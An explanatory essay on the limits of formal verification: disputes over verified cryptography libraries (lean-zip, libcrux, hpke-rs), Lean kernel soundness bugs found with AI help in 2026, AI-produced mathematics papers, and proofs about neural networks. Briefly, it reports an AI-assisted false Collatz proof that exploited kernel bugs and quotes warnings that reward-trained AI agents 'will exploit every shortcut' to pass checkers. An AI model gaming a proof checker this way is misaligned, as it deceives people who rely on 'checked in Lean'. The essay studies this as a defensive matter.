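Some readers complained that the headline misleadingly suggested that the proof was wrong. One reader compared it to blaming a test suite for a bug in a file the tests never covered. Both bugs were outside the proof, as the post explains. The runtime is also separate from Lean's kernel, which checks proofs and has had faults of its own. The blogger replied that users run the whole program and do not care which layer lets an attacker in.

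The readers were right about the headline, since nobody found a bug in the functions proved correct in Lean. But the post was a response to an announcement that lean-zip was verified from end to end, and people who had read only the announcement would reasonably have expected lean-zip not to fail on a 156-byte file.

### Cryspen's libcrux, and what counts as verified code

The dispute over lean-zip was good-natured, and the developers soon had a fix for the runtime. The dispute over libcrux was less friendly and involved software that people depend on. Cryspen, the library's developer, advertised it as offering the highest level of assurance. The messaging app Signal uses it for ML-KEM, a standard method of agreeing on a secret key that is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* described the company's ML-KEM code as formally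 verified, without the qualifications Cryspen added later.

In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different keys and signatures from the same input on two kinds of ARM computer. Some ARM processors lack an instruction that speeds up SHA-3, a function for scrambling data. On those processors libcrux used unverified replacement code that passed the wrong arguments. According to the public advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025), this led to incorrect shared secrets and invalid signatures. Cryspen fixed the bug, but Symbolic Software says that Cryspen made no announcement and that an outside programmer had to file the advisory.

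Symbolic Software is the consultancy of Nadim Kobeissi, another cryptographer. On 5 February 2026 it published four new findings about libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs, and it later added a fifth. The most dangerous was in hpke-rs, which uses a 32-bit counter to number the messages it encrypts. After about 4.3 billion messages, the counter returns to zero and the library reuses the numbers with the same key. That allows an attacker to compare messages, as in the KRACK attack on Wi-Fi. The code's check for this could not work because it compared the counter with a number too large for the counter to reach.

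Kobeissi had submitted corrections for the first four. According to Symbolic Software, Cryspen closed all four submissions, accused the firm of "putting the community at risk", blocked its account, and then applied the same corrections without credit. However, Cryspen's advisory of 12 February, preserved in GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the bugs it covers. The advisory does not cover the counter in hpke-rs.

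Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied publicly for the company, also on 12 February. He admitted introducing the faulty ARM code, and pointed out that libcrux was an early release, only partly verified. The rest of the dispute was about his next statement: "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code". He said Cryspen would be very interested to hear of any such bugs.

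To support this, Bhargavan described HACL\*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers generated 135,000 lines of C and assembly from verified code, and the compiler added 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years they twice found mistakes in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the 1,800 unverified lines. Bhargavan helped to build the library, but the record he described is impressive if accurate, because those lines were little more than one percent of the total.

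### A specification that disagreed with correct code

Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, answered with *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), which reported two mistakes in the specification of ML-KEM and one in a proof.

The first error, a wrong rounding constant, is easy to check. ML-KEM works with whole numbers from 0 to 3,328 and shortens some of them to d bits before sending them. To restore a shortened number x, the recipient multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can round by adding half the divisor before dividing, then dropping the remainder. The specification should have added 2ᵈ⁻¹, which is half of 2ᵈ, but it added 1,664, which is half of 3,329, rounded down. That constant is correct for shortening, which appears just above in the file.

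| d | x | Correct result | Result in the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (0 + 1) / 2 → 0 | (0 + 1,664) / 2 → 832 |
| 4 | 1 | (3,329 + 8) / 16 → 208 | (3,329 + 1,664) / 16 → 312 |

The program used the correct constant, so no user got a wrong number. Nobody can prove that a correct program matches an incorrect specification, so if Cryspen had tried to complete the proof for this part of the library, it would have failed and discovered the mistake. The specification had been wrong since August 2024, while a project status file marked the module that depended on it as fully verified.

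The mistake in the proof lasted for a similar reason. One lemma states that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, all fit into a single bit. The proof tool did not report this because the project's build instructions set it to *admit* the slower files, meaning accept their theorems without checking them. Symbolic Software searched the project and found no automatic run that turned the checking on. Yet Bhargavan had written that same day that every proposed change "must reverify all the code before being merged".

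These three findings do not contradict Bhargavan's claim that nobody had found a bug in verified code, if the claim means only that no proved function had given a wrong result. But that reading makes the claim almost impossible to refute, because the company can answer any discovery of a missing or false proof by saying that the code was not really verified. Users had to rely on the status file, which was wrong. Bhargavan had also counted specification mistakes among the bugs in HACL\*, so it would be odd to exclude them for libcrux.

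Kobeissi was not entirely fair either. The three mistakes did not affect the running program, but a reader of the headline about bugs in "verified code" would probably expect encryption that fails.

### The thirteen flaws, and the comparison with Amazon

Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, brought the findings together. After a major rewrite, the paper counts thirteen flaws, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi sorts them into five types of failure at the verification boundary and offers a quick way to look for them in other libraries. Six of the flaws show how much they differ:

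| Where it was | The flaw | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement code for some ARM processors | Wrong arguments passed to part of SHA-3 | Produced wrong keys and signatures |
| Message counter in hpke-rs | Returned to zero after 4.3 billion messages | Reused numbers that must never repeat |
| Wrapper around a verified decryption routine | Mishandled the routine's error report | Let one malformed message crash the program |
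| Specification of ML-KEM | Wrong rounding constant | Made a correct proof impossible |
| Proof about ML-KEM | Claimed that 12-bit numbers fit into one bit | Left another proof resting on a false statement |
| Specification of multiplication in ML-DSA, a signature method | Wrong formula, which other proofs assumed | Made the proofs for some Intel processors unsound |

The third bug was in code that the verification did not cover. The verified routine correctly reported that the message was invalid, but the unverified code around it stopped the whole program instead of passing the report on. Somebody had commented out the correct line.

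Kobeissi also compared libcrux with the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library. *Crux, a Precise Verifier for Rust and Other Languages* (2024) describes some of that work, in which Galois and Amazon verified C and assembly code without modifying it. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in both libraries, but the projects managed them differently, especially in how systematically they documented the limits, whether they ran the proofs automatically, and how clearly they told users what the proofs covered. This seems to be Kobeissi's most useful result, because it suggests that such failures come with verifying part of a large program, and that a company can control whether its users know about them.

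### The quarrel over advisories

Rust programmers can run a tool that checks the libraries they depend on against RustSec, a public database of known flaws. The tool does not warn them about flaws that RustSec does not list. Kobeissi submitted entries for the counter and for the crash, and a RustSec maintainer closed them and later blocked him. The most detailed account is flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that takes Kobeissi's side throughout. According to an update of 25 March, Cryspen then submitted its own entries with the severity ratings Kobeissi had proposed, and the same maintainer accepted them within an hour.

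By then GitLab's advisory database included Cryspen's policy of publishing an advisory for every libcrux release that fixes a bug. The company had also begun revising its documentation in February to describe its guarantees more precisely. Kobeissi's conduct may have annoyed the people who had to deal with him, but the bugs were real, and users needed to know about them regardless of who reported them.

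Both companies had a commercial interest in the dispute. Cryspen makes its money from verified software and has a European grant to develop a verification product. Symbolic Software sells security audits, and its post about Cryspen's verified code ends by inviting readers to hire it. In May 2026 it released a competitor to hpke-rs, and Symbolic Software's *hpke-ng* (2026) advertises that the new library was faster in 43 of 62 comparisons. These interests don't affect the arithmetic of the rounding constant, which anyone can check, but they are a reason to be careful with either side's characterizations.

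### The tool that translates the code

In April Kobeissi turned from the library to hax, the tool Cryspen uses to verify it. Hax translates Rust programs into F\*, a language designed for proofs, and Cryspen proves theorems about the translation. The theorems apply to the original program only if the translation preserves its meaning. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes three ways it may not. Hax can change the meaning of the code, it can treat an operation as a black box, and it lets programmers add unproved assumptions.

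Kobeissi wrote five short programs to demonstrate these gaps. One prepares a secret key for Ed25519, a signature method, and is supposed to set a certain bit to 0 but sets it to 1. The next line tells the prover to assume that the bit is 0. The prover can prove anything from these two contradictory facts, so it approves the rest of the function. Ordinary tests pass too, because the resulting signatures are still valid.

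Another program correctly implements the cipher ChaCha20, which repeatedly rotates strings of bits by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. Hax's library declared the rotation operation without defining what it does, so the prover would have accepted a weaker cipher that rotates by 15, 11, 7 and 6 places.

These programs show errors that hax could miss, but they don't show that libcrux contains such errors. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* reports that only three of the five pass the full check. The other two fail because of an unrelated limitation in F\*, although Kobeissi says that projects using hax usually exempt such files from checking. A reviewer could find the false assumption about Ed25519 by searching the source code for the command that introduces it. Kobeissi accepts that hax works as promised for simple calculations and loops with fixed limits, which make up much of cryptography.

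In June, Cryspen moved its cryptographic engineering into a new company so that it could concentrate on verification tools, according to its *Announcing CE Labs* (2026). It has since renamed itself pereq. Later in the year, Cryspen announced a version of hax that can produce Lean code using another tool, Aeneas, which Kobeissi had named as an example of the approach needed to close two of the gaps. Users of the new version still have to trust a translation, though it is a different one.

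### What the proofs have delivered

Counting bugs gives a one-sided picture, because people rarely report the flaws that a proof prevented. The effort to verify Rust's standard library is useful here because its organisers published both what they proved and what they failed to prove. Almost every Rust program uses this library, and about 7,500 of its functions are "unsafe", meaning that the compiler cannot check that they use memory correctly.

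Cook, Delmas and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, describe a public contest that began in November 2024 and pays people for proofs. After sixteen months, contributors had written 725 of the small programs that set up a proof for the main tool, Kani. A new tool then generated 16,748 more. Each calls one function with symbols that stand for every possible input, and Kani tries to show that no input leads to certain memory errors:

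| Result | Functions |
|---|---|
| In the library | 33,955 |
| Skipped by the tool | 17,207 |
| Attempted but not proved | 4,778 |
| Proved free of the errors that Kani checks for | 11,970 |

Cook and colleagues distinguish among the 11,970 functions. Most are ordinary functions with little that could go wrong. Another 622 are unsafe functions that passed without any stated conditions for safe use. Kani may simply not check for the errors these could cause, so Cook and colleagues call them candidates for human review. Including functions whose proofs were written by hand, 989 satisfied a formal statement of what they require and guarantee.

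The campaign found no new memory-safety flaws. Cook and colleagues take this as a sign that the existing tests were good, and argue that the campaign's value lies in the guarantee for each proved function. Several of them work for Amazon, which has a stake in the tools. But they report that the work exposed wrong results in some processor-specific operations and mistakes in safety comments, and they note that nobody has verified Kani.

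In November 2026, *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) reported that Microsoft researchers had found memory-safety bugs in the same library, some of which ordinary "safe" code could trigger. Such a bug would refute the campaign's claims only if it were in one of the proved functions and of a type that Kani checks for. About two-thirds of the functions had no automatic proof, and Kani does not check for data races or some kinds of misused pointer. Because Cook and colleagues had published these limits, anyone who knows where a bug is can work out whether it contradicts the claims. That was much harder with libcrux, where the status file, the code comments and the build instructions gave three different answers.

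AI has also made proofs much cheaper. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports a full functional verification in 11.4 hours for $466.99, once people had supplied the specification and a library of trusted facts. Galois had needed about nine person-months of expert work to verify two algorithms. The paper says its proof covers the portable version of the code but not the faster versions for particular processors, the kind of code that failed in libcrux in 2025.

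In the largest result so far, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the key-agreement and messaging protocols in Signal's own library. The proofs apply to the machine code, so they don't rely on trusting the compiler. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report that the project lasted four weeks and found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it examined. The researchers also tried older versions of Signal with known flaws, and the system identified the flaws and could not complete the proofs. This is a good test of a specification, because one that was too weak would have let the old bugs through.

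Lean's kernel checks the 6.5 million lines of proof, so no one needs to read them. But the result also depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of the processor. That is roughly three times the length of seL4's C code, and a mistake like the one in libcrux's rounding constant would be in those lines.

Some developers of verified software now put a warning in the name. On 28 November, Verified Garbage (2026) introduced a cryptographic library written entirely by AI, with Lean proofs that its assembly code is correct and does not leak secrets through timing. Its developers call it experimental.

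## Trusting the proof checker, from the four-colour theorem to proofs written by AI, 1976 to 2026

Anyone who relies on the Signal proofs also relies on Lean's kernel. Mathematicians have had to trust computers in a similar way since 1976. Their best safeguard has been to keep the kernel small and check its work with other programs. In the summer of 2026, people using AI systems found several ways to make Lean's kernel accept false statements. That October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code, and mathematicians had to decide what they could conclude from "checked in Lean".

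### Two proofs that referees could not fully check

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. A proof begins by supposing that some maps need five, and takes the smallest such map. If it contained a country with three neighbours, merging that country into one of them would produce a smaller map, for which four colours are enough. When the country is restored, its neighbours use at most three colours, so it can take the fourth, and the map does not need five. The smallest counterexample therefore cannot contain a country with three neighbours. Mathematicians call such an arrangement *reducible*.

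Every map contains a country with at most five neighbours. Kempe's 1879 proof tried to cover each possible number of neighbours but failed at five. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois replaced that case with a list of well over a thousand larger arrangements. They argued by hand that every counterexample must contain at least one of these arrangements, and used more than a thousand hours of computer time to show that each is reducible, meaning that it cannot appear in a smallest counterexample. No referee could repeat the calculation by hand. Doubts lingered until 2005, when Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research finished a machine-checked proof in Rocq, then called Coq.

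The same difficulty arose with Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no packing of equal spheres fills more than about 74 percent of space. The proof's twelve referees reported that they were 99 percent certain of it but could not certify all the computer calculations. The Annals of Mathematics published it in 2005, and Hales's project to check it by machine produced a complete formal proof in 2014. The formal proof took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

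### Small kernels and second checkers

Trusting a formal proof means trusting the program that checks it. In the 1970s Robin Milner designed a programming language, ML, so that only a small part of a proof assistant, the kernel, would need to be trusted. As Lawrence Paulson explains in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), the kernel defines "theorem" as a type of data that only its functions can create. One such function might take the theorems "if A then B" and "A" and return the theorem "B". The rest of the proof assistant can create theorems only by calling these functions.

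Lean and Rocq also store each finished proof as a *proof object*, a complete record that a separate program can check. Anyone can write such a program, and several people have for Lean. Slides from June 2026 list Lean's official kernel and three other checkers, and claim that disagreement between them "exposes bugs that neither would catch alone" (Lean, 2026).

The approach had a good record. Nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous major version, during its lifetime, but nearly everyone who used Lean 3 was trying to write a valid proof.

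### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that repeating a simple step will eventually take any positive whole number to 1. The step halves the number if it is even, and multiplies it by three and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 7, this gives 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Extensive testing has found no exception.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof in Lean, produced with the help of AI. Both the official kernel and nanoda, the main independent checker, accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof was invalid because it exploited a bug that let the kernel accept a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a few lines and reported it on 28 July, and the Lean developers had a fix within an hour.

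The bug concerned data types defined partly in terms of themselves, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. For some of these definitions, the kernel builds a simplified copy and checks that instead of the original. The copy left out certain parts, so a proof could contain an invalid expression there that the kernel never checked. Only a program that sent its definitions straight to the kernel could trigger the bug, because the software that reads ordinary Lean files would detect the invalid expression first.

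Some people suggested banning such programs. De Moura rejected this because an attacker can always bypass the outer software, for instance by writing the stored proof files directly. The kernel therefore has to reject bad input on its own.

Nanoda did not have this bug and checked the hidden expression. But Kumar had used an old version with an unrelated bug, fixed a week earlier, which made it accept some invalid expressions. The expression hidden from the official kernel was of exactly this kind. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of nanoda's bug. A third checker, lean4lean, would not have helped, because its programmer had copied the code containing the bug from the official kernel.

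De Moura concludes that a second kernel is still a good safeguard, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs. If two checkers each wrongly accept one bad proof in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both will accept about one in a million. But this gives less protection against an AI system that keeps trying until something passes, because it may eventually find a bad proof that both accept. De Moura warns in his slides, *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, that AI agents trained by trial and reward "will exploit every shortcut". The Lean Language Reference now puts unreviewed AI proofs in the same category as deliberately malicious ones.

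### A summer of kernel bugs

The Collatz bug was one of several. The Lean developers rate each by whether it also defeats *comparator*, their tool for checking proofs from people who may be cheating. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) and *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) record the repairs:

| Release | What it repaired | How far the fault reached |
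|---|---|---|
| 22 July | A kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator unaffected |
| 28 July | The Collatz bug | Comparator affected; the old nanoda fooled by a separate bug |
| 10 August | More kernel bugs, most of them found with OpenAI's help | One more affected comparator; nanoda caught all those found with OpenAI's help |
| 14 September | Three more ways to prove a contradiction, found with OpenAI's internal models | Nanoda also accepted one of the false proofs |

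One of the September faults was an integer overflow, like that of the sum in Bentley's binary search. Lean counts how many parts of a program are using each piece of data, and it kept the count in 32 bits. On a machine with enough memory, someone could make the count wrap around and use the resulting error to prove a contradiction. De Moura published a second postmortem, about this wider bug hunt, on 24 August.

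Paulson, who built the rival proof assistant Isabelle, thinks Lean's kernel does too much. In Isabelle and its relatives, programmers derive complicated data types and recursive functions from a few basic axioms, outside the kernel, so mistakes there cannot produce a contradiction. Lean builds the complicated types into the kernel, which is where the Collatz bug was. Paulson admits that deriving them from axioms is like "breaking rocks", and that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

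Paulson also knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Within two days de Moura had reported several such cases, in which nanoda caught the bugs that OpenAI helped to find. These bugs came from a deliberate search, so they show that a second checker can catch such errors, but not how often one has kept someone from accepting a false theorem.

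### A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

In September the security company Trail of Bits published a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem a few lines long, with Lean's usual check marks beside it. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that Lean's kernel was not at fault.

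Lean can carry out a calculation in two ways. The kernel can work through the logical definition step by step, or Lean can compile the definition, run it and trust the result. The second way, *native evaluation*, is much faster. For one function that cuts pieces out of text, the two methods gave different answers on certain extreme inputs. The logical definition returned an empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole original. Someone using both methods could prove that the empty text equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction prove anything.

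This is a model gap like the one in binary search, since the logical definition did not describe what the machine did. It was also easy to detect, because Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on, and this proof's list included an extra axiom recording the trust in compiled code. A reader who looked only at the check marks would have missed it. The developers fixed the more dangerous part of the fault within about three hours and the rest within five days.

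### Proving the kernel correct

De Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* on 15 October that Claude, supervised by Joachim Breitner of the Lean development organisation, had written a new kernel, con-leche, and proved it consistent. The theorem is that everything con-leche accepts is true in a mathematical model built from sets. A contradiction is not true in any model, so con-leche can never accept one.

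Relying on the theorem means assuming that the set theory is consistent and that the official Lean kernel checked the proof correctly. The compiler and supporting software that turn con-leche into a running program also have to work. To reduce this last risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler fault would now have to affect both languages in the same way to make both kernels accept a false proof.

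Con-leche is also fast, checking mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds. Lean now includes a command that checks a project with the official kernel and four others. De Moura warns that the present method will not scale to the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

Hales addresses a deeper worry, that Lean's logic might itself be contradictory. In 1997 Benjamin Werner showed how to translate ordinary set theory into the kind of logic Lean uses, and how to translate a version of that logic back into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. Any contradiction in that version would therefore produce one in the extended set theory. Mathematicians who trust set theory have little reason to doubt the logic, and the bugs of 2026 were all in programs rather than in the logic itself.

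### The 722 papers

Formal proofs had meanwhile become easy to produce. Anthropic announced on 4 September that its AI had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, this time genuinely, in 13 million lines of Lean written in 11 days. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers by an internal model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company took advice from an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study on how to release them. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the papers into 372 groups.

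People disagree about how many of the papers came with Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has promoted Lean for years, writes in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that around 45 percent of the 722 papers had some, which would be about 325. Later in the same piece, he refers to 290 theorems with Lean code. De Millo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, put the number of machine-verified papers at 162 and attribute the figure to OpenAI.

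The most likely explanation is that they were counting different things. The 372 groups correspond roughly to problems, and 162 is 44 percent of 372, so the 162 and the "around 45 percent" may both refer to groups, and the 290 to individual papers within them. This is only an inference from the arithmetic. On any of these counts, more than half of the papers had no Lean code. OpenAI has withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

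### Four questions to ask about "checked in Lean"

Buzzard proposes four questions for anyone who reads that a theorem has been checked in Lean. Artificial Wasteland, a website that publishes machine-checked results, then put them to 26 of its own Lean files and reported the results in Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* (2026). Each question guards against a different failure:

| Question | What may be wrong if the answer is no | Example |
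|---|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the one in the paper? | Lean has checked a different theorem | About 38 of OpenAI's papers |
| Does the code compile? | Nobody can confirm that Lean accepts the proof | Two of Artificial Wasteland's files, under the newest Lean |
| Does the proof use only the stated axioms? | It may depend on an unproved assumption | Trail of Bits' proof of Fermat |
| Does a second kernel accept it? | The first kernel may have a bug | The Collatz disproof, with an up-to-date nanoda |

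Buzzard illustrated the first question with two lines of Lean that seem to state Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement is that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. But in Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though a sound kernel would reject any attempted proof of it.

A mistake in the other direction is more dangerous. Suppose someone wrote that n must be both at least 3 and less than 3. No number satisfies both conditions, so the statement would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of something that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.

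An expert can usually spot such errors in a two-line statement, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the Lean statement means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence against a definition that leaves out a group, since the theorem would then be false, but weaker evidence against one that is too broad, because a longer list makes the theorem easier to prove.

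The roughly 38 OpenAI papers are a simpler case, because their Lean code does not state each paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. The code does prove that corollary. Buzzard calls even this impressive, and notes that OpenAI never claimed the code covered the main result. A reader who saw the Lean file beside the paper could wrongly conclude that Lean had checked the conjecture.

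Artificial Wasteland's results support the same conclusion. Six kernels accepted all 26 of its files, but 13 statements on its pages went beyond what the files proved. The site has since corrected them, although it had nothing to gain from finding the mistakes.

### A correct theorem and an unchecked paper

Even when the written and Lean statements of a theorem match, Lean has checked only the Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two tasks that people call autoformalisation. An AI system can read a written proof and produce any Lean proof of the same theorem, or it can translate the written proof faithfully, step by step. The first task is easier, but success at it does not show that the written proof is correct.

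For example, suppose a paper claims that n² + n is always even because n² and n are both even. That argument is wrong, since both are odd when n = 3. An AI system asked to formalise it might instead use the fact that n² + n = n(n + 1), the product of two consecutive integers, one of which must be even. Lean would accept this proof, and the theorem would be true, but the paper's argument would still be wrong. Anyone who relied on its claim that n² is always even would repeat the error.

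Bastounis and colleagues add that a written proof may establish more than the formal one does. Mathematicians often cite a step in the middle of a paper, or adapt its method to another problem, and the Lean certificate for the main theorem may not cover either. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), a study of proofs from Euclid's *Elements*, proposes a remedy. It splits a written proof into segments and formalises each one, so that a reader can match every step on the page to a step in Lean.

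### De Millo and Lipton return

De Millo and Lipton think the OpenAI release confirms what they and Perlis wrote in 1979. In their new paper, they call the release "industrial pollution of the mathematical ecosystem" and make three arguments, about specification, regress and utility.

The argument about specification is that an AI system can misunderstand a problem when it writes the definitions, and then give a flawless proof of the wrong statement. The argument's example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cubic hole sealed inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Mathematicians took about a century to define the solids for which the formula holds.

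Buzzard's findings support their concern. The example supports it less, because a proof assistant would have rejected Euler's formula for solids with holes, and its user would have had to find a better definition. They also predict that formal provers "will always report *FAILED*" for interesting theorems, but the formal proofs of the four-colour theorem, the Kepler conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem had already refuted that.

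The regress argument is that trust has to stop somewhere. A Lean user trusts the kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system it runs on. De Millo and Lipton cite Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture, which showed that a compiler can insert a fault that is absent from the source code. They also cite "the summer of Lean soundness bugs", a phrase they credit to the mathematician Terence Tao, although the post they refer to is a guest post by Hales on Tao's blog.

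They are right that no tool removes the need for trust, but they exaggerate how much trust is still needed. They say a reader must trust the AI system's private reasoning, but a reader of a Lean proof can ignore that reasoning because the kernel checks the finished proof, regardless of who or what produced it. They treat OpenAI's withdrawn papers as evidence against the whole automated process, but according to Buzzard those papers had no Lean code. They also discuss the summer's bugs without mentioning the verified kernels that followed.

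### Knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why

The argument about utility is the strongest, because it would hold even if Lean were perfect. De Millo and Lipton question the use of an unreadable proof, because a certificate conveys one bit of information, verified or not, whereas people can learn methods from a good proof and use them elsewhere. They think an unreadable proof does not function as a proof at all.

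Hales gives a different account of what mathematics is for, and values above all its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". An engineer who uses a theorem needs it to be true and may never read the proof. This is clearest in verified software, where nobody wants deeper insight from the proof that Signal's encryption code is correct, and Signal's users mostly need to know whether it is.

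Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, takes a position between these in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", because he does not know a result for himself until he has studied it. He objects to treating problems as solved on the day a company posts its papers. The theorems that Lean has checked were already proved that day, so his objection to them concerns what mathematicians have learned, but for the papers without Lean code it also concerns whether the proofs are right.

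Formalised mathematics can be both reliable and understandable. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about AI and sympathetic to the goal of formalising the whole subject, but they warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that a rushed effort would probably do "lasting damage". A kernel would accept a library of correct theorems with badly chosen definitions, but people would find it hard to read and build on.

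### How outsiders reviewed the results

De Millo and Lipton want AI companies to present their results to mathematicians in person. The American Mathematical Society accepts almost any reasonable abstract for its meetings, so a company could pick one theorem and send someone to explain it and take questions from the audience. Instead, they say, companies are reportedly using hand-picked referees who know where a paper came from and what verdict the company expects. They consider this a violation of the ethics of peer review.

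Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof before it announced the result. He put the code in a sealed environment, in case it did something harmful, and tried to compile it, but his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims until he had seen the code compile. The company then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled. His published verdict, quoted in a discussion thread started by jlebar (2026), was that the code proves the theorem "with no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics".

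Anthropic chose the reviewer and supplied the computer, so this was not an independent review in De Millo and Lipton's sense. But Buzzard refused to vouch for code he had not compiled, and he later explained publicly what he had done. Unlike most referees' reports, the test can be repeated by anyone with a large enough computer.

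## Claims that AI systems can be proved safe, 2017 to 2026

By 2026 AI systems could prove theorems about encryption code and about whole numbers, but proving anything about the AI systems themselves is much harder. People who call AI "provably safe" may mean any of three things:

- a neural network has some precisely stated property;
- an AI system has written a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification;
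- a powerful AI system will not cause serious harm in the world.

Researchers have proved properties of small networks and of programs written by AI. Nobody has proved that a powerful AI system will not cause serious harm, and researchers disagree about whether such a proof is possible.

### Proofs about a neural network

A neural network is a long formula full of numbers, called weights, that training has set. In a common design, each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Two such units are enough for a small example with one input, x:

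y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1).

One can prove that y is never more than 1 by checking each case. If x is negative, both terms are 0 and so is y. If x is between 0 and 1, the second term is 0 and y = x. If x is more than 1, y = x − (x − 1) = 1. Each unit has two cases, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to check one by one.

In 2017 Guy Katz and four colleagues at Stanford University published Reluplex, a program that splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary. They tested it on experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's advice filled a table of about two gigabytes, which 45 small networks could approximate in about three megabytes. Each network takes the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five pieces of advice: carry on, turn gently left or right, or turn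 sharply left or right.

One property was that "carry on" does not get the best score when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching fast. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks the group tried. It also found an input that made one network violate a different property.

The proof covers every combination of numbers in that range, which no set of tests could do. But it rules out only one bad answer in one situation. It does not show that the turn the network recommends will avoid a collision, or that the sensors have measured the distance correctly.

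Such proofs usually treat weights as exact real numbers, but a computer rounds them. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps about seven decimal digits. In the small example, y is exactly 1 whenever x is more than 1. But if x is 100,000,000, the computer rounds x − 1 up to 100,000,000, and y comes out as 0. As with Bentley's binary search, a proof that is mathematically correct fails to describe what the computer does.

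Kai Jia and Martin Rinard of MIT showed in 2020 that this can defeat a real verifier. They used image classifiers that the verifier had declared robust on certain images, meaning that no change below a set size could alter the label. They found changes within that limit that did alter the label when the network ran on an ordinary computer. They had to search for these changes, so the result matters most when somebody is attacking the system.

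The best verifiers can now prove properties of this kind for some networks with millions of weights, but large language models are far bigger. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds calls even a model with a few billion weights "wildly larger" than anything these tools can usefully verify. He maintains Hypothesis, a popular program for testing software on random inputs, and says he supports formal verification but dislikes exaggerated claims about it.

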